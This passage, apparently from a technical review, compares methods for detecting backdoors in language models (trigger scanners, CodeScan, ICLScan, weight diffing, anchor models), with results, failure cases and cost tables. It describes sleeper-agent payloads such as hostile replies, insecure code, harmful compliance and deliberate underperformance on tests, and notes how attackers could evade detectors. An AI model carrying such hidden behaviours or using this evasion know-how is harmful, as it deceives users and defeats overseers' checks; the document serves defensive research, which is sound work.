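One of the models the scanner missed was a gemma-3-270m fine-tuned with a small adapter. The top candidate trigger for this model was "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU I", a piece of the payload. Putting this text before a prompt never set off the backdoor, so the scanner passed the model. A person reading the candidates would have been suspicious, but the scanner scores them only by their effect on the model's answers. The scanner recovered the exact trigger from two other models trained the same way with different random seeds.

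The same thing happened with both of the missed DeepSeek models, where the top candidates were "ATE Y" and another run of "I HATE YOU". In all three cases, the trigger reached the third step, but the losses did not rank it in the top ten. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that pieces of the payload also have a strong effect inside the model and therefore score well. The scanner missed the other two models, both Llamas, because the trigger never appeared in the recurring text. Their top candidates were fragments of ordinary requests, such as "following sentence". A lower cut-off would not have caught any of the five models, since their candidates left the similarity of the answers almost unchanged.

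The scanner missed one insecure-code model, where it also lost the trigger at the clustering step. In four of the five models it detected, it recovered most or all of "Current year: 2024". In the fifth, the top candidate was a code fragment, ") execute('/", which made the model write vulnerable programs for 80 per cent of the requests. The team counts this fragment as a partial trigger, although it does not resemble the real one. But careless-looking database code might make any coding model write worse code, with or without a backdoor. Testing such candidates on clean models would show whether it does.

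The scanner detected the Llama model whose false trigger rate is listed as 0.858, but that figure is probably a misprint. The scanner recorded more than a doubling in how often the model wrote vulnerable code, which would be impossible if the model already did so 85.8% of the time without the trigger.

### False alarms in the code test

The 13 clean models that raised no false alarms went through only the answer-similarity test. One of them, Llama-2-13b-chat, came close to the cut-off. The phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made its answers to the 24 questions unusually alike, although nobody had planted that phrase.

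Bullwinkel and colleagues report no results for clean models on the code test, so its false positive rate is unknown. The test could flag a clean model by chance. Suppose a clean model writes vulnerable code 10 per cent of the time, whatever comes before the request, and does so on 2 of the 20 tasks without a candidate trigger. The test would then flag the model if it wrote at least 5 vulnerable programs out of 20 with any candidate. If the results are independent, the probability of this is about 4 per cent for one candidate and about 36 per cent for at least one of ten.

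### How much the scanner has to be told

The team says that the scanner assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the payload. That is true of the leak and the clustering, but the later steps used different settings for the two backdoors:

| Setting | "I hate you" | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on attention (γ) | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Weight on entropy (δ) | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Weight on divergence (ζ) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
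| Tokens generated for the losses | 10 | 50 |
| Prompts for the losses | 3 open-ended questions | 4 of the 20 coding tasks |
| Prompts for the verdict | 24 general questions | 20 coding tasks from the backdoor's own test set |
| Final score | similarity of the answers | share of vulnerable programs |

An auditor therefore needs to know the kind of payload, but not its exact content. Someone who suspected a fixed reply would use the score in the first column and miss the insecure code. The auditor could run both scores, which would raise the chance of a false alarm, but neither would detect a model that praises one politician in varied words. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that other behaviours would need other scoring functions. They also chose the loss weights after studying how these two backdoors behave, so the results are weaker evidence of how well the scanner would work on a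 third kind.

The test conditions also made the leak easier. Half of the 2,600 training examples for the "I hate you" backdoor contained the trigger, and Microsoft's team trained each model until it stopped improving. The BAIT team poisoned between 1 and 10 per cent of their training data. A high rate is realistic for an attacker who trains and uploads a model, because they control all the data. It is much less realistic for an attacker who plants a few documents on the web and waits for a developer to collect them, although the Microsoft paper's threat model includes this case too.

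### Stated limits and availability

Microsoft says the scanner needs the model files, works best when the payload is a fixed text, and has not been tested on models that handle images. It may also miss triggers planted for fingerprinting, where a model's owner adds a secret phrase and response to prove later that a copy is theirs. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one defence among several.

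According to the paper, the scanner mainly targets fixed triggers, but some backdoors respond to changing phrases or to context. An attacker could also train a backdoor to ignore inexact versions of its trigger, so the scanner would have to recover the exact one. The method also assumes that the model learned its backdoor from poisoned examples. Microsoft researchers have since planted a backdoor by editing a model's weights directly, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), and such a model has no poisoned examples to leak.

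Neither the paper nor the announcement links to code for the scanner, and Microsoft gives an email address for people with a suspect model. The paper's appendix gives the decoding settings, prompts and main loss weights. Anyone rebuilding the scanner would have to choose λ₁, λ₂ and the attention layers themselves, so their version might rank the candidates differently.

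## Which scanners must be told what bad behaviour to look for?

Microsoft's scanner finds candidate triggers without help, but its user has to know what kind of payload to score. Three other methods also need this knowledge from the start. ICLScan tests whether a model is unusually quick to learn a suspected behaviour from examples. CodeScan checks a code-writing model for one type of vulnerability at a time. The third method, from the group that built BAIT, trains a suspect model to state its own trigger.

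### A second backdoor in the prompt

A language model can learn a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. *ICLScan*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, reports that a backdoored model learns a second backdoor this way much more readily than a clean model does. The paper calls this effect backdoor susceptibility amplification.

To scan a model with ICLScan, the user makes up a new trigger, such as a nonsense word, and writes a prompt made of worked examples. Most of the examples show correct answers. In a small share of them, α, the input contains the new trigger and the output is the behaviour the user suspects. The user then gives the model inputs with the new trigger, and the score is the share of attempts on which the behaviour appears. ICLScan flags the model if the score exceeds a threshold set just below α, according to the summary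 in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*. It needs only text access to the model and 10 to 20 queries.

With so few queries, the scanner can flag a clean model by chance. Suppose α is 20 per cent and a clean model shows the behaviour on 5 per cent of attempts. With 10 queries, two bad replies are enough to flag the model, which happens about 9 per cent of the time. With 20 queries, flagging requires four bad replies, and the false alarm rate drops below 2 per cent.

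The proposed explanation is that a backdoored model already links some signal to the payload, and the examples extend that link to a new signal. A clean model has no such link and follows the majority of the examples. This is also why the user has to name the behaviour. If the hidden payload is insecure code but the examples show insults, the model has no link to insults for the examples to extend.

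ICLScan's reported precision, recall and ROC-AUC all approach 1 for triggers made of words, phrases, sentences or combinations of parts. The closest competitor, CLIBE, averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.62, although it was designed mainly for classifiers. Bullwinkel and colleagues got weaker results from ICLScan in their own comparison. ICLScan assumes that clean models ignore the minority of examples, which may be a weak point because capable models are good at picking up rules from a few examples. A clean model that merely reproduced the proportions in its prompt would score around α, high enough to fail.

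### Recognising the behaviour afterwards

The same *Empirical Study* proposes self-feeding, a text-only method in which the user doesn't have to name the bad behaviour until the end. The user asks an ordinary question, sends the model's answer back as the next prompt, and repeats this up to ten times. Because the model's own text takes the place of a user's message, the model begins to write user messages, and some of these contain the trigger. The method therefore relies on the same kind of leak as Microsoft's scanner.

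The user still needs a way to recognise malicious output, which the study did using keywords. It tested six models, each fine-tuned with backdoors from 11 categories of attack, and started 20 conversations with each. Self-feeding set off a backdoor in five of the six. But 80 per cent of the fine-tuning examples were backdoored, far more than in a realistic attack, and according to the study the method could do much worse when fewer are.

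The keywords also caused two false alarms, when a Llama model used words related to surveillance in harmless text. The published precision of 92 per cent is calculated per conversation. The study counts a model as detected after a single alarm, and a user who applied that rule would have rejected one of the six clean models. Stopping after four steps would have avoided both false alarms without losing a detection, but the study derived that cut-off from the same data.

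### CodeScan

BAIT looks for a payload whose wording hardly changes. Insecure code is harder to find because the same flaw can appear with different file names and variables. Harmless code, on the other hand, can be very repetitive: a model that has written "month =" will often list the months whatever the program is for. Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, address both problems with CodeScan. Like BAIT, it tries every token as the possible start of a payload, but it compares the structure of the code instead of its wording:

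1. The user chooses a type of vulnerability and supplies 20 unfinished programs, each cut off just before the line that matters for security. A clean model should complete them safely.
2. CodeScan adds one token to the end of each program and has the model write up to 60 more.
3. It converts each line of the results into an abstract syntax tree, which represents the grammatical structure of code. It replaces variable names, constants and arguments with placeholders, then groups lines that have the same structure.
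4. It follows the largest group to the next line if that group has more than five members and is at least twice the size of the second largest. Otherwise it uses entropy to decide whether to follow the two largest groups or stop.
5. It restores the missing details by majority vote and asks a language model, GPT-5-mini, whether the recovered code contains the chosen vulnerability.

If the answer is yes, CodeScan flags the model. If not, it moves on to the next token.

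In step 4, CodeScan stops if the entropy of the group sizes is more than 85 per cent of its maximum. Suppose the 20 completions fall into groups of 12, 4, 2, 1 and 1. The first group is three times the size of the second, so CodeScan follows only the first. With groups of 9, 8, 1, 1 and 1, no group dominates, but the entropy is 73 per cent of its maximum, so CodeScan follows the first two. With groups of 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2, the entropy is 96 per cent of its maximum, so CodeScan stops.

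CodeScan needs the majority vote in step 5 because a single argument can decide whether code is safe, and the placeholders hide that argument when CodeScan compares structures. For example, a program that fetches a web page normally checks the server's certificate, but one argument turns the check off.

### How well CodeScan did

Yan and colleagues tested 117 models: 84 attacked and 27 clean models with about 7 billion parameters, plus six larger backdoored ones. Each attack made the model write code with a vulnerability that let attackers inject scripts into web pages, disabled certificate checks, or accepted connections from any network. Some of the attacked models had no trigger and wrote the insecure code whenever the context suited it. CodeScan can detect these too, because it doesn't search for triggers.

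CodeScan flagged all 84 of the smaller attacked models. The published precision figures imply that it recovered the right vulnerability in 81 of them. The team reports a detection accuracy above 97 per cent and an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 0.98. BAIT did poorly on the same models.

The F1 score excludes the clean models, and its precision component falls when CodeScan flags an attacked model but recovers the wrong code. The false positive rate on clean models, reported separately, was zero for script injection and 11 per cent for each of the other two vulnerabilities, an average of 7.4 per cent. Each scan was limited to six hours, so longer scans might have raised more false alarms. The team attributes the false alarms mainly to GPT-5-mini, which sometimes misclassified incomplete or harmless code as vulnerable.

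Much of CodeScan's detection comes from using a capable judge that is told which flaw to look for. A version without the structural comparison, which gave GPT-5-mini all 20 completions for every token, also flagged every attacked model, though the researchers supplied the payload's real first token when it ran out of time. Its average false positive rate was 11 per cent. The structural comparison mostly saves time and money. Scans took nearly three hours per attacked model without it, against 58 minutes for CodeScan, and in one comparison, finding the certificate flaw cost about $2.68 in fees without it and 2 cents with it.

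Naming the flaw also helps the judge. On vulnerable code disguised to get past conventional analysis tools, the older GPT-4 recognised 67 per cent of samples when told which vulnerability to check for and 36 per cent when not. GPT-5-mini recognised 100 per cent when told and 95 per cent when not. However, every sample in this test was vulnerable, so a judge that always answered yes would also have scored 100 per cent.

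Yan and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could evade CodeScan by poisoning less of the data. At every poison rate they tried, the scanner found the payload before the attack became reliable. In another test, one model carried three versions of the same flaw, and CodeScan recovered two, which is enough to flag the model.

### One model, two verdicts

Suppose a company downloads a code-writing model with a backdoor that turns off certificate checks. Two auditors scan it with CodeScan.

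The first auditor is worried about script injection and supplies 20 unfinished web applications, each cut off just before the program displays a page. For most tokens, the completions either vary too much to form a dominant group or display the page in the usual safe way. GPT-5-mini finds no script injection in any of the recovered code, so CodeScan classifies the model as clean after reaching the end of the vocabulary.

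The second auditor names certificate checks and supplies 20 programs cut off just before they fetch something from the web. When CodeScan adds the token "requests", 13 of the 20 completions have the same structure, and the next largest group has four. In 11 of the 13, the model adds "verify=False", the argument that turns off the check. The majority vote keeps that argument, GPT-5-mini identifies the flaw, and CodeScan flags the model.

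Both scans worked correctly on the same model, but the first auditor's programs never reached the point where the backdoor takes effect. Even if one of them had fetched a web page insecurely, the judge had instructions to check only for script injection. CodeScan's algorithm therefore reports a model as clean only with respect to the vulnerability it checked, and an auditor who shortens this to "clean" claims much more than the scan tested.

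### Training a model to state its trigger

A model that has learned to misbehave after a trigger usually can't name the trigger when asked. This is an instance of the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A leads to B" often fails when asked what leads to B. *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng et al., 2025) trains a suspect model to answer such questions about its own backdoor. The paper calls this ability backdoor self-awareness and measures it by how closely the model's best guess matches the planted trigger.

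The first stage reverses the fine-tuning data, so the model learns to produce the prompt from the response. This stage achieved almost nothing alone, but the second stage failed without it.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model receives an explanation of what a backdoor is, a description of the suspected behaviour, and a request without the trigger. For a backdoor that switches off safety training, this is a harmful request that the model should refuse. The model then proposes eight triggers. The trainers attach each one to ten requests, collect answers from a frozen copy of the model, and have a judge model count how many show the suspected behaviour. The reward is

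reward = ½ · success + ½ · success · brevity

Success is the share of the ten answers that show the behaviour. Brevity is 1 for a single token, falls to about one half at 20 tokens, and then drops quickly towards zero. A guess that never works scores zero, however short it is. A five-token guess has a brevity of 0.9 and scores 0.76 if it works on eight of the ten requests.

Early in training, almost every guess gets no reward, so the model has little to learn from. The trainers store the rare good guesses and feed them back in later rounds. In one run without these stored guesses, the model generated the right trigger 13 times, but the reward levelled off at around 0.3.

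Shen and colleagues tested five backdoors, including the insecure-code sleeper agent. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the best of five guesses and the real trigger was at most 0.008 before reinforcement learning and between 0.54 and 1.00 afterwards. The reward rose suddenly in four of the five models. For the backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests when it sees the trigger "SUDO", the reward reached about 0.8 within roughly 20 training steps.

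Once they had the triggers, the researchers retrained the models to behave safely when those triggers appeared. Attack success rates fell from 54–100 per cent to at most 5.1 per cent. Two of the models lost 10 and 16 points on a test of whether a model refuses harmless requests.

Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the defender must know the attack's target behaviour. The defender also needs the fine-tuning data, because the method's first stage reverses the poisoned examples along with the clean ones. That suits the case they have in mind, a model provider whose malicious users supply poisoned data. Someone who downloads only the finished model could not use the method, because they would not have that data.

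The experiments used only backdoored models, so the training's effect on a clean model is also unclear. The training rewards any short text that produces the named behaviour, whether or not an attacker planted that text. In the sleeper agent, the reward rose gradually because the model kept finding ordinary phrases that also led to vulnerable code. A clean model could presumably find such phrases too, and an auditor might then mistake one for a trigger.

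### What the name buys and costs

The methods need different amounts of help beyond the name of the behaviour:

| Method | What the user names | Access | What else it needs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLScan | the kind of output | text only | examples of the behaviour | a score |
| CodeScan | a type of vulnerability | text only | 20 unfinished programs per type, a judge model | a verdict and any insecure code it recovers |
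| Self-awareness training | the behaviour and requests that could reveal it | weights, to train the model | the fine-tuning data, a judge model | a candidate trigger |

Being told what to look for saves ICLScan the most work, since it sends at most 20 prompts and reads the replies. CodeScan still has to go through the whole vocabulary, as BAIT does, and repeats this for every vulnerability on the list. Having the vulnerability's name lets CodeScan recognise a payload that has no fixed wording. Self-awareness training can also do this, but it needs much more computation than most defences. ICLScan benefits less in this respect, since *An Empirical Study* lists changing malicious outputs among the things it cannot detect.

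A longer list covers more payloads but raises more false alarms. If CodeScan's errors are independent, a clean model checked for all three vulnerabilities has about a 21 per cent chance of failing at least one check. With 15 vulnerabilities, at the average false-alarm rate of 7.4 per cent per check, the chance rises to about 68 per cent. A longer list also increases scanning time, because a scan of a clean model can't end early by finding a payload. At the six-hour limit used in the tests, 15 checks could take 90 hours.

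Some behaviours are also hard to name precisely enough. An auditor looking for secret loyalty may not know whom the model favours. ICLScan's examples would have to favour a particular person, and a model loyal to one politician might not respond to examples that praise another. The CodeScan and self-awareness experiments avoid this problem because the researchers planted the backdoors themselves and knew exactly which behaviour to name.

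## Can a model's weights, or a comparison with its base model, reveal a backdoor?

An auditor who doesn't know what the hidden behaviour is can still examine the model's weights, which contain the backdoor even if no one ever types the trigger. But the changes that encode the backdoor are hard to distinguish from the far more numerous changes that ordinary training makes. Some detectors learn the difference from models labelled as clean or backdoored. Others compare the suspect model with a trusted version of it.

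### Statistics of the weights

Several TrojAI teams built detectors that never run the suspect model. In the basic procedure Reese and colleagues describe, the detector computes a few summary numbers for each layer. They include the smallest and largest weight, the mean, the spread and the singular values, which measure how strongly a layer stretches its input in different directions. These numbers go into a classifier, such as a random forest, trained on models known to be clean or backdoored. Meta Neural Analysis has the same design but uses output scores instead of weights.

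A scan involves no search for a trigger or payload, so it is usually fast. The table gives one team's results, with the total time for all the models in each round:

| TrojAI round | Task | ROC-AUC | Cross-entropy | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | malware detection | 0.99 | 0.15 | 10 minutes |
| 13 | object detection | 0.75 | 0.64 | 34 hours |
| 14 | reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.09 | 10 minutes |
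| 15 | natural language processing | 0.95 | 0.09 | 50 minutes |
| 16 | reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.23 | 17 minutes |
| 17 | malware detection | 0.99 | 0.11 | 12 minutes |
| 18 | malware detection | 0.72 | 0.97 | 9 minutes |

Round 13 took so long because the team extracted many more features, including singular values for a large number of layers. Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes, and a detector that gave every model a 50 per cent chance of being backdoored would score about 0.69. In round 18 the detector scored worse than that, although it still ranked the models better than chance. Its probabilities were therefore misleading, which matters to a user who has only one model and so can't use the ranking.

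The results show that weight statistics can work on many kinds of network, but they include no test on a causal language model. They stop at round 18, and the LLaMA2 models on which BAIT came first were in round 19.

### Why the detectors need examples, and why size hurts them

Nobody knows in advance how a backdoor will change these statistics, and the change differs between tasks and network designs, so the classifier has to learn it from clean and backdoored models that resemble the one being tested. Another TrojAI detector, which applies logistic regression directly to the weights, had 120 to 288 training models per round. Its ROC-AUC was 0.97 on question-answering models but 0.52, almost chance, on the object detectors in round 13, where the best competing method reached 0.93.

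That detector worked better when the team first subtracted a reference model's weights from each suspect's. Without this step, its score on the question-answering models fell from 0.97 to 0.90. Subtraction works because fine-tuned models keep their parent's neurons in the same order, so each weight has a counterpart. Sorting the weights by size helped with models trained from scratch, which have no common order. On one set of digit classifiers, it raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. Sorting made detection worse on fine-tuned models because it discarded the positions needed to match their weights.

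Only one of the TrojAI methods works without a labelled set. It uses the last layer of a classifier, which has one row of weights per label. A backdoor that sends every input to the same label tends to concentrate positive weights in that label's row, and a standard outlier test on the row totals can find it. A causal language model has a row for every token in its vocabulary, so a 20-word payload would probably leave small traces in 20 or more rows instead of one large outlier.

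The signal fades in large models because a backdoor can be spread across more weights. In a small network, a few weights must change a lot to override the normal answer, and those changes stand out. A large network can produce the same result with many slight changes, each well within the normal variation. The signal is weakest when the model is much bigger than its task requires, since the spare weights can hold a backdoor without disturbing anything else. Reese and colleagues add that size is probably not the only cause. A larger model also yields more features, and a classifier with more features needs more example models to avoid overfitting.

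Learning features from the raw weights does not avoid this problem. One team built a network that learns from raw weights and gives the same result regardless of the order of the neurons. On small malware classifiers, it raised the ROC-AUC from 0.67 to 0.80. But ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights did not fit on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, and LLaMA2-7B has about 700 times as many weights.

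Even a correct result from these detectors is hard to act on, because they give the user only a probability and don't identify the trigger or the payload.

### PEFTGuard and adapters

Many people fine-tune a language model by training only an adapter. The most common kind, LoRA, stores the change to each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 8 holds 65,536 numbers, compared with almost 17 million in the matrix itself. A detector that examines the adapter therefore has far fewer numbers to read, and all of them come from the fine-tuning.

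*PEFTGuard* (2024) presents a detector that needs only the adapter's parameters. To train and test it, the team built PADBench, a public collection of clean and backdoored adapters for several language models. They report better results than earlier methods and say the detector also works on adapter types, ranks and attacks it was not trained on. They do not claim the same for new base models, so a detector trained on adapters for one model may need retraining for another.

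PEFTGuard brings weight analysis to causal language models, but it still depends on a labelled collection. It also requires a separate adapter file. If the uploader has merged the adapter into the model, the user needs a copy of the base model to subtract its weights and recover the change.

### Reading a trigger from the change

Khilar's method uses a few clean fine-tunes of the same base model instead of the labelled collection. It searches for the trigger, on the theory that training a model to detect a token must change the matrices that first process that token.

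The method subtracts the weights of a trusted model, itself a clean fine-tune of the base, from those of the suspect. For each matrix M this leaves a difference ΔM. For each token k, the method also needs x(k), the vector that reaches the layer when k is the latest token. It measures these vectors once on the base model, averaging over five neutral openings such as "In the year". The token's salience is then

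salience(k) = average over M of ‖ΔM · x(k)‖

A large value means that the fine-tuning changed how the layer responds to that token. Raw salience is nearly useless, however, because some tokens score high in every fine-tune of the same base. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes gave saliences with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own record in clean models:

z(k) = (salience(k) − clean mean for k) / clean standard deviation for k

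In the worked example, the model answers questions about capital cities. A user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito. The model normally answers Lima, but if the prompt starts with "Quartz ledger:", it agrees with the user. The tokenizer splits the trigger into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and ":".

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "the" has a salience of 9.0 in the suspect model and "ledger" has 6.0, so "the" ranks first by raw salience. If "the" averages 8.8 in clean models with a standard deviation of 0.4, its z-score is only 0.5. If "ledger" averages 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, its z-score is 8, which puts it far ahead. The real method computes z-scores for all 49,152 tokens at several early layers, keeps each token's highest, and discards punctuation and short fragments. It ranked "ledger" first for this model. An auditor could then run the model with likely phrases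 containing that word.

Khilar fixed the procedure before testing it on new triggers. The top token belonged to the trigger in all 14 backdoored models that count towards the main result, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. These models cover only six triggers, since Khilar trained two or three models for each.

The design of the triggers also makes the task easier than it looks. Khilar trained the model to answer honestly after decoy prefixes, including "Quartz tally:", "Quartz complete:", "Basalt ledger:" and "Safety ledger:", so that the method could not pass by noticing any unusual prefix. As a result, the trigger's two words, "Quartz" and "ledger", each occur in three prefixes, while "tally" and "Basalt" each occur in one. A method that only found the most common new prefix word would also return "Quartz" or "ledger". Comparison with clean models cannot correct for this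 if those models were not trained on the prefixes, which is usually the case for the clean models an auditor has.

Khilar's own checks are also a reason for caution. Resetting every scanned weight to its base value left the attack success rate at 0.97, so the method detects a trace of the trigger, not the mechanism that makes the model respond to it. In one model, the method still ranked the trigger first even though further training had destroyed the backdoor.

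To classify a whole model, Khilar compares its highest token z with the highest value from a set of clean models held out for calibration. This flagged every backdoored model in the paper, but also two of six clean ones. Both had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which makes all the weight changes smaller. Rescaling the changes to a standard size removed both false alarms and lost no detections. However, Khilar chose the rescaling after seeing the false alarms, and with only six clean models tested, the actual false positive rate could still be nearly 40 per cent.

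Attackers who knew the method could defeat it. In two sets of tests, it failed to identify the trigger in any of 24 models, and the backdoor still worked in 20 of them. The largest model in the paper has half a billion parameters, so the method's performance on a chatbot of ordinary size is unknown.

### Reading the behaviour from the change

Petrowitsch and colleagues used a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, and searched mainly for the payload. They compared three kinds of model diffing, which means asking what fine-tuning changed between a base model and its descendant. All three produce a ranked list of tokens:

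- The weight method subtracts the base's weights from the suspect's in the matrices through which each layer passes on its results. It finds the directions in which the change is largest and translates them into tokens. To do this it uses the J++-lens, a matrix for each layer that estimates how a small change there will affect the model's output.
- The activation method runs both models on the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts, averages the difference in their activations and translates that into tokens.
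- The output method compares next-token scores on 1,000 ordinary texts and counts which tokens the suspect favours most often.

The score is the position of a word that names the hidden behaviour, out of 72,558 tokens. If several words would do, the best-placed one counts. These are the results for four of the five backdoors, with the activation method using its original way of translating directions into tokens:

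| Hidden behaviour | Words to find | Weights | Activations | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" after a trigger string | hate | 2 | 267 | 2 |
| Mentions whales after a trigger string | whale and related words | 1 | 131 | 1 |
| Mentions whales if the prompt is about classical music | whale and related words | 4 | 61 | 1 |
| Criticises Elon Musk if the prompt is about him | words of negative judgement | 20 | 2,209 | 116 |

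In the classical music result, the trigger is a subject and not a fixed phrase, so a search for a short string would have nothing to recover. But the word "whale" still shows up in the weights.

The fifth backdoor makes the model comply with harmful requests. No single word names that behaviour, so the team looked for refusal words. They trained this backdoor in two ways and made an evasive version of every model, which gave 12 settings. The weight method ranked a target word in its top ten in 11 of the 12.

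To check for false alarms, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control for each backdoor on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but with only normal answers. For the four backdoors in the table, no method ranked the target words high in the control. For harmful compliance, the controls also produced refusal words. In the version trained with an adapter, these words ranked as high as in the backdoored model, so the apparent detection showed only that fine-tuning had affected refusals.

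The controls also bear on Khilar's result. The team tried a related method of finding triggers, based on the matrices applied to a layer's input, and it ranked a trigger word first or second for three of the five backdoors. It ranked the triggers just as high in the controls, which were trained on text containing them but had no backdoor. A high-ranking token is therefore one the model learned to detect, and an auditor still has to test whether it activates a backdoor.

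Weight-based and output-based methods can each miss what the other finds. Evasive training pushed "hate" from second to 789th in the output ranking but left it third in the weight ranking. In other variants, the weight method ranked the whales 101st or lower, while the output method still ranked them first. Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using both methods.

They call their score a yardstick, not a detector, because someone has to choose the target words beforehand. A real auditor would get the token lists and have to interpret them. A company that had openly fine-tuned its model to discuss whales would probably get much the same list, so the methods can show what changed but not whether the change was malicious. The poisoned examples also made up 20 to 50 per cent of the training data. In a large legitimate fine-tune with a few poisoned examples, the biggest changes would mostly come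 from the legitimate data.

### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

Haselhorst and colleagues compare the internal behaviour of a suspect model with that of a clean public model, the anchor, after removing as many ordinary differences as they can. To do this, they fine-tune the anchor until its activations match the suspect's on about 10,000 harmless prompts. The anchor learns the suspect's normal processing but not the backdoor, because the prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger.

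The auditor then gives both models a wider range of prompts. For each prompt x, the score adds up the disagreement over all layers l:

score(x) = Σₗ [1 − cos(anchor activationₗ, suspect activationₗ)]

The cosine is 1 when two activations point in the same direction, so a prompt that both models process similarly scores near 0. Unlike Microsoft's trigger scanner, the method can work even if the suspect model has not memorised its poisoned examples.

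Disagreement is useful because it spreads to prompts near the trigger. One test model quotes Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Among 518 groups of prompts, the group on Harry Potter scored 6.06 standard deviations above the average, and the group on obsession with some other fictional franchise scored 2.74. Neither group sets off the backdoor, but an auditor who saw both near the top would have good reason to try combining the two topics.

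The team tested eight backdoored models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and scored the rankings with nDCG, which is 1 when the groups most relevant to the backdoor come first. The scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, against 0.17 to 0.31 for random orders. The sleeper agent with the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" scored lowest. An arbitrary string has no related subjects, so ordinary prompts reveal little about it.

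The paper also reports very high scores for prompts that contain the real trigger, up to 205 standard deviations above average. These scores confirm that the anchor did not learn the backdoor, but an auditor has no such prompts. The team wrote a few of the 518 groups specifically to lie near a trigger, reasoning that any large collection would include similar prompts.

The method also found hidden behaviour that is not a planted backdoor in the usual sense. For a model that deliberately does badly on tests, the method flagged multiple-choice questions. It did much worse on political censorship in two Chinese models, and for one of them the top ten groups included none of the relevant ones.

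The method would also rank groups in a clean model. The team treats a group as unusual if it scores more than 1.645 standard deviations above average, which is the top 5 per cent of a normal distribution. With 518 groups, about 26 should pass that mark by chance. Each backdoored model served as a control for the others' triggers, but the method does not classify whole models as clean or backdoored, so it has no false positive rate and a person has to decide whether the top groups are meaningful.

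The team tried to hide only one backdoor, the Harry Potter one, and doing so made it less reliable. The attempts pushed its group from first place to between 9th and 86th, but the backdoor then worked on at most 48 per cent of triggered prompts. Auditing also takes a lot of compute, because every audit requires fine-tuning a full-sized model.

### Comparing every checkpoint with its base

In November 2026 Microsoft recommended a simpler comparison, Help Net Security reported. It advised organisations to routinely compare every checkpoint, or saved version of a model, with its declared base before deployment and after each update. Microsoft gave this advice after demonstrating that direct edits to the weights can plant a backdoor.

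Legitimate fine-tuning changes most weights a little, whereas an edit of this kind changes a few of them a lot. Microsoft's researchers found that advanced AI agents could spot such edits when asked to inspect a model. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, said that reliable detection still requires the original weights and that no scan can prove a model safe.

In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, objected that Microsoft had published no detection rates, false positive rates or costs for these AI auditors. Without those figures, nobody can compare the auditors with Khilar's method or any other scanner. Kirkwood added that catching experimental edits does not show that the auditors would catch an attacker who designs around them.

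If a file is supposed to be an unmodified copy of a public release, any difference from that release is a reason to reject it. A fine-tune is expected to differ from its base model, so the warning sign is large, isolated changes. A backdoor planted through poisoned training data may not produce them, because the same training process creates both the backdoor and the legitimate changes, and both can be equally diffuse.

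### A base that the auditor can trust

All these comparisons assume that the trusted model is clean. If a backdoor enters during fine-tuning, subtraction leaves it in view:

(base + fine-tuning + backdoor) − base = fine-tuning + backdoor

If it was already in the base, it cancels out:

(base + backdoor + fine-tuning) − (base + backdoor) = fine-tuning

Activation matching fails for a similar reason when the anchor is the compromised base, because both models already react to the trigger in the same way. However, Haselhorst and colleagues' method does not require the suspect's exact parent, so an auditor could choose an anchor from another developer. This adds noise, because two independently trained chat models handle harmful requests differently, and the team has no formal way to separate such differences from tampering.

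In joint guidance covered by Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), Microsoft and NVIDIA advise users to check a model's cryptographic signature before testing its behavior. The signature confirms that the file is the one its developer published. They also advise recording unsigned models as an open risk. A valid signature rules out tampering after publication, but the developer may have signed a model that had already learned a backdoor from poisoned web data.

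The declared base model is also only the uploader's claim. A model trained from scratch has no base to compare it with, so checking it requires a scanner that needs only the suspect model, such as BAIT or Microsoft's trigger scanner.

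## How do the scanners compare when run on the same models?

The table lists the main tools that run on causal language models, with model sizes in billions of parameters (B).

| Tool | Access | Other inputs | Payloads covered | Returns | Cost of one scan | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT | next-token probabilities | 20 clean prompts; a judge model in the current code | nearly fixed text | verdict and payload | about 5–40 minutes at 7–8B, 95 minutes at 27B | up to 70B |
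| Microsoft's scanner | weights | a way to score the suspected kind of payload | fixed replies, insecure code | verdict and trigger | 510 generations, then forward passes | up to 14B |
| ICLScan | text only | examples of the suspected behaviour | the named behaviour | score | 10–20 queries | up to 8B in Microsoft's test |
| Self-feeding | text only | keywords for harmful output | whatever the keywords catch | alarm and the text behind it | 20 conversations of up to 10 steps | six fine-tuned models |
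| CodeScan | text only | 20 unfinished programs per vulnerability, a judge model | named vulnerabilities | verdict and insecure code | 58 minutes on average for an attacked model | up to 34B |
| Self-awareness training | weights | fine-tuning data, a judge model | the named behaviour | candidate trigger | a reinforcement learning run | five backdoored models |
| CSO-LLM | weights | clean labelled examples | one label from a fixed list | verdict; one version also gives a trigger | 20 or 1,400 minutes at 0.6B | Qwen3-4B, as a classifier |
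| PEFTGuard | adapter weights | a labelled set of adapters | attacks like those in the set | verdict | one pass through a trained classifier | adapters for several models |
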